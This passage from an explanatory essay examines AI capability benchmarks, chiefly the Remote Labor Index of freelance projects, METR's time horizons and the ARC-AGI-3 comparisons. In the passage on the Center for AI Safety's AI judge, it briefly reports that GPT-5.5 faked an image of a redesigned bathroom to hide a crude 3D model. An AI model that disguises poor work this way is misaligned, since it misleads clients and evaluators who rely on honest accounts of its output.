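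There is also little sign that people would treat the score as final. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. According to AGI Society, neither named a definition or a test. Marcus, a co-author of the AGI score, responded to Huang by pointing to a different list, ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

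A full score also wouldn't show that an AI could do people's jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how from the score, and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost everything better and more cheaply than human workers.

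## Tasks taken from paid work: the Remote Labor Index

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on that AGI score, also helped build the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which tests the economically valuable skills the score leaves out. The RLI consists of freelance projects that professionals were paid to do, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advertisement. An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through many steps by itself, gets the same kind of brief and files as the freelancer had. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the result.

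### Where the projects came from

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Most of the final 240 projects came from this group, and most of the rest came from professionals whose work the researchers found online.

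The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

The researchers excluded physical work, teamwork and anything that required talking to the client. They also left out work that takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and, for privacy reasons, most legal work. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories.

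The researchers excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already complete many of those projects, so including them would provide little information. They didn't remove individual projects from other categories for this reason, so the filter is much milder than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, but it also makes AI look worse. If writing made up a fifth of the market and an AI could do 90% of it, a score of 41% on everything else would become 51% overall.

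### Would a client accept the work?

Judges read the brief, compared the AI's work with the professional's, and decided whether the AI's was at least as good and "would be accepted by a reasonable client". They had up to 20 minutes for each comparison, and the majority verdict of three judges counted. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects the AI passed.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the AI work failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The researchers' other checks are better evidence that the judgments were accurate. They re-examined every success, and two of them judged a random sample of 50 projects again and found no work that had been wrongly rejected.

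The human baseline is 100% because the professional's own work sets the standard. The study has no results from a second freelancer given the same brief, who presumably wouldn't match the first every time. The projects also range from architecture to music, and hardly anyone could do them all, so the gap is between one AI and many specialists, as with Humanity's Last Exam.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

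When the researchers released the test in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. GPT-5, which had just received 57% on the AGI score, completed 1.7%.

Judges found that 45.6% of the AI work was of poor quality, 35.7% was incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. Some work had several of these faults. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Agents did better at sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when this meant looking at or listening to it.

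Scoring by dollar value instead of number of projects would have changed the results. Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4, but they were worth more ($1,180 compared with $858).

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The harness had also improved, giving agents up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it accepted them. The published scores don't separate the effect of these changes from that of better models.

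The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model it delivered was crude, but a judge had to open the file in the right software to see that.

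Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers this gain enough by itself to show that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible.

A pass-or-fail score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, even if ability improves steadily. Suppose a project has 20 parts and the client wants all of them right. An AI that gets each part right 83% of the time will complete about 2.4% of such projects. If it improves to 95.7%, it will complete about 41%. So the score of 2.5% didn't necessarily mean that AI was far from succeeding, and the rise to 41.3% doesn't necessarily mean that models became 16 times as capable.

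### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in hours of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It isn't how long the model can run by itself.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very slow attempts.) It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. One way to write such a curve is

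probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × log₂(*H* / *t*)))

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With invented values of *H* = 4 hours and *β* = 1, a model would succeed on 88% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 12% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half.

In early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Mineault and colleagues give that model's horizon as 16 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so this is roughly the longest horizon that set of tasks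 can measure.

In the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

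The original tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that horizons grew similarly in other fields but from different levels, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Even within software, the time a task takes a human is a rough guide to whether a model can do it. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

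The Center for AI Safety found that the time professionals took to complete an RLI project didn't predict whether models would succeed at it. For example, the models couldn't transcribe music, which a professional can do fairly quickly, but in a few minutes they finished some coding that would take a person hours.

Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for them. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend seems more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), various changes to the analysis altered the horizons' doubling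 time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

### Did other gaps predict the gap on freelance work?

Five models have scores on both ARC-AGI-3, the test with the unexplained games, and the RLI:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 8.3% |
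| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 41.3% |

The two tests rank the models almost identically, but the comparison covers only five models, and their release dates alone could explain the similar rankings. The agreement also depends on the harness. With the providers' adapters, Astra scored about 2 points higher than Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3 but completed half as many freelance projects.

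The ARC-AGI tests predicted the models' ranking on the freelance projects much better than they predicted the size of the gap with humans. With its adapter, Astra had closed the ARC-AGI-3 gap almost completely, but it still failed about 79% of the freelance projects. GPT-5.2 came within about 7 points of the average person on ARC-AGI-2 but completed only 2.5% of the projects.

METR's horizons would also have been a misleading guide to RLI results. Opus 4.6 completed 4.2% of the projects. Its horizon was about 12 hours and the median project took people 11.5 hours, so it would have completed about half of them if human time were a common scale. Part of the difference is probably that passing an automatic check is easier than satisfying a client.

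A similar difference appears within AI research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work at two AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses the objection that employees may assign some impossible tasks, which would make the horizons on real work look too short.

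Even two tests based on paid work can give different results. Mazeika and colleagues cite OpenAI's GDPval, which covers tasks shared by many professions, such as writing and web research. AI performed close to human professionals on GDPval in the same month that it completed 2.5% of projects on the RLI. More recently, Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5.5 still does slightly better than Fable 5.2 on a version of GDPval, although it completes about half as many RLI projects.

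A proper test of prediction would use older models to work out how two scores are related, forecast a new model's score before anyone measures it, and check whether the forecast beats one based on release date alone. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, did most of this for METR's horizon. Using 14 earlier models and a combined score from other benchmarks, Donahue predicted a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos a month before METR added it to its chart. That matches the figure Mineault and colleagues give. But this is only one forecast, mainly about software, and METR's measurements become unreliable at around 16 hours.

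Nobody seems to have published a test of whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict results on freelance work. Zhou and colleagues' method of matching a task's demands to a model's abilities might work for freelance projects, but it needs a detailed profile of each model, which a single gap between human and AI performance can't provide.

### When the most common tasks are the ones AI does worst

Someone who wants to use an AI system needs to know how well it will do on their own tasks. This is hard to predict because AI performance is uneven. Gans calls this unevenness "artificial jagged intelligence" and models what happens when an organisation's mix of tasks differs from a benchmark's.

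Suppose that an AI scores 95, 90 and 40 on three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | AI's score | Share of the benchmark | Share of the organisation's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 1/3 | 10% |
| 2 | 90 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 3 | 40 | 1/3 | 70% |

The benchmark average is 75, but the organisation can expect 55.5 (0.1 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.7 × 40) because it mostly uses the AI for what the AI does worst. Another organisation with the first and last shares swapped could expect 88.5 from the same system.

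If *e*ᵢ is the AI's error rate on one kind of task, *u*ᵢ is that task's share of actual use and *b*ᵢ is its share of the benchmark, then

extra errors in use = Σ (*u*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × *e*ᵢ

The sum is positive when the organisation weights tasks with high error rates more heavily than the benchmark does. In the example it is 19.5 points, the difference between 75 and 55.5. Gans calls this an exposure effect and stresses that it is predictable.

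The model also shows which improvements would help most. Raising the third score from 40 to 60 would add 14 points for the organisation but fewer than 7 on the benchmark. Gans therefore recommends that AI companies publish scores for each category so that customers can apply their own weights.

An agent's overall success rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved checking on the training of new models, but only 25% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. At these rates, a team could expect about 68% success if it had four checking tasks for every coding task, and about 36% if it had four coding tasks for every checking task.

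The RLI counts each project equally, so its 41.3% is also an average over its particular mix of projects. A studio that mainly buys animation could get a very different result, as could a company that mainly buys the kinds of writing the RLI excludes.

### Is economic value a good reason to choose a task?

Mazeika and colleagues can defend their choice of tasks better than most test-makers can. Clients wanted this work done for reasons unrelated to AI, so the tasks weren't picked to make models fail, except that the index leaves out writing. A market also comes close to providing a population of tasks, since researchers can count the jobs people buy and see what they pay. Choosing tasks this way suits OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is also based on economic value.

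They also argue that success would be evidence of general ability. When electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, the people could learn new jobs but the calculators couldn't. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having been tailored to those particular tasks, would probably have many of the general skills that let people move to new tasks.

That argument is plausible for an AI that does everything, but much weaker for one that completes 41% of a set of projects. Those successes could come from general skills or from extensive training on the kinds of work that customers pay for. The RLI doesn't measure how quickly a model would learn an unfamiliar job, which is what Chollet and LeCun would want to know.

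A price also reflects things other than the intelligence a task requires. If many people can do a difficult job, it may pay badly. Planning a family holiday or comforting a friend usually pays nothing, so it gets no weight. The calculators earned their owners money without being intelligent in any general sense.

Choosing tasks by economic value also leaves open which work to include. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject weighting tasks by their share of the economy. Their test concentrates on fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on it, compared with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the RLI, but neither score is the better estimate of how far AI is from general intelligence.

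The economy will also change in response to AI. If software can design logos for a few cents, people will pay freelancers less for logos and hire them for other things. A test updated to match the work people are paid to do would gradually lose the tasks that AI does well, as the RLI did with writing. Its scores could stay low even while AI improved. Keeping the original 240 projects avoids this problem, but they will become a less accurate sample of paid work.

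Like the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, most of these projects are too specialised to support the existence claim. Some of the early failures are better evidence, because an ordinary person would notice that a video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. An AI that made such mistakes across many kinds of work would fit the narrower version of the claim fairly well.

An AI that scored 100% would matter a great deal to freelancers, but Mazeika and colleagues say it might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the RLI and similar tests to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions. RLI tasks come with a complete brief and the necessary files, whereas freelancers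 often have to find out what the client wants.
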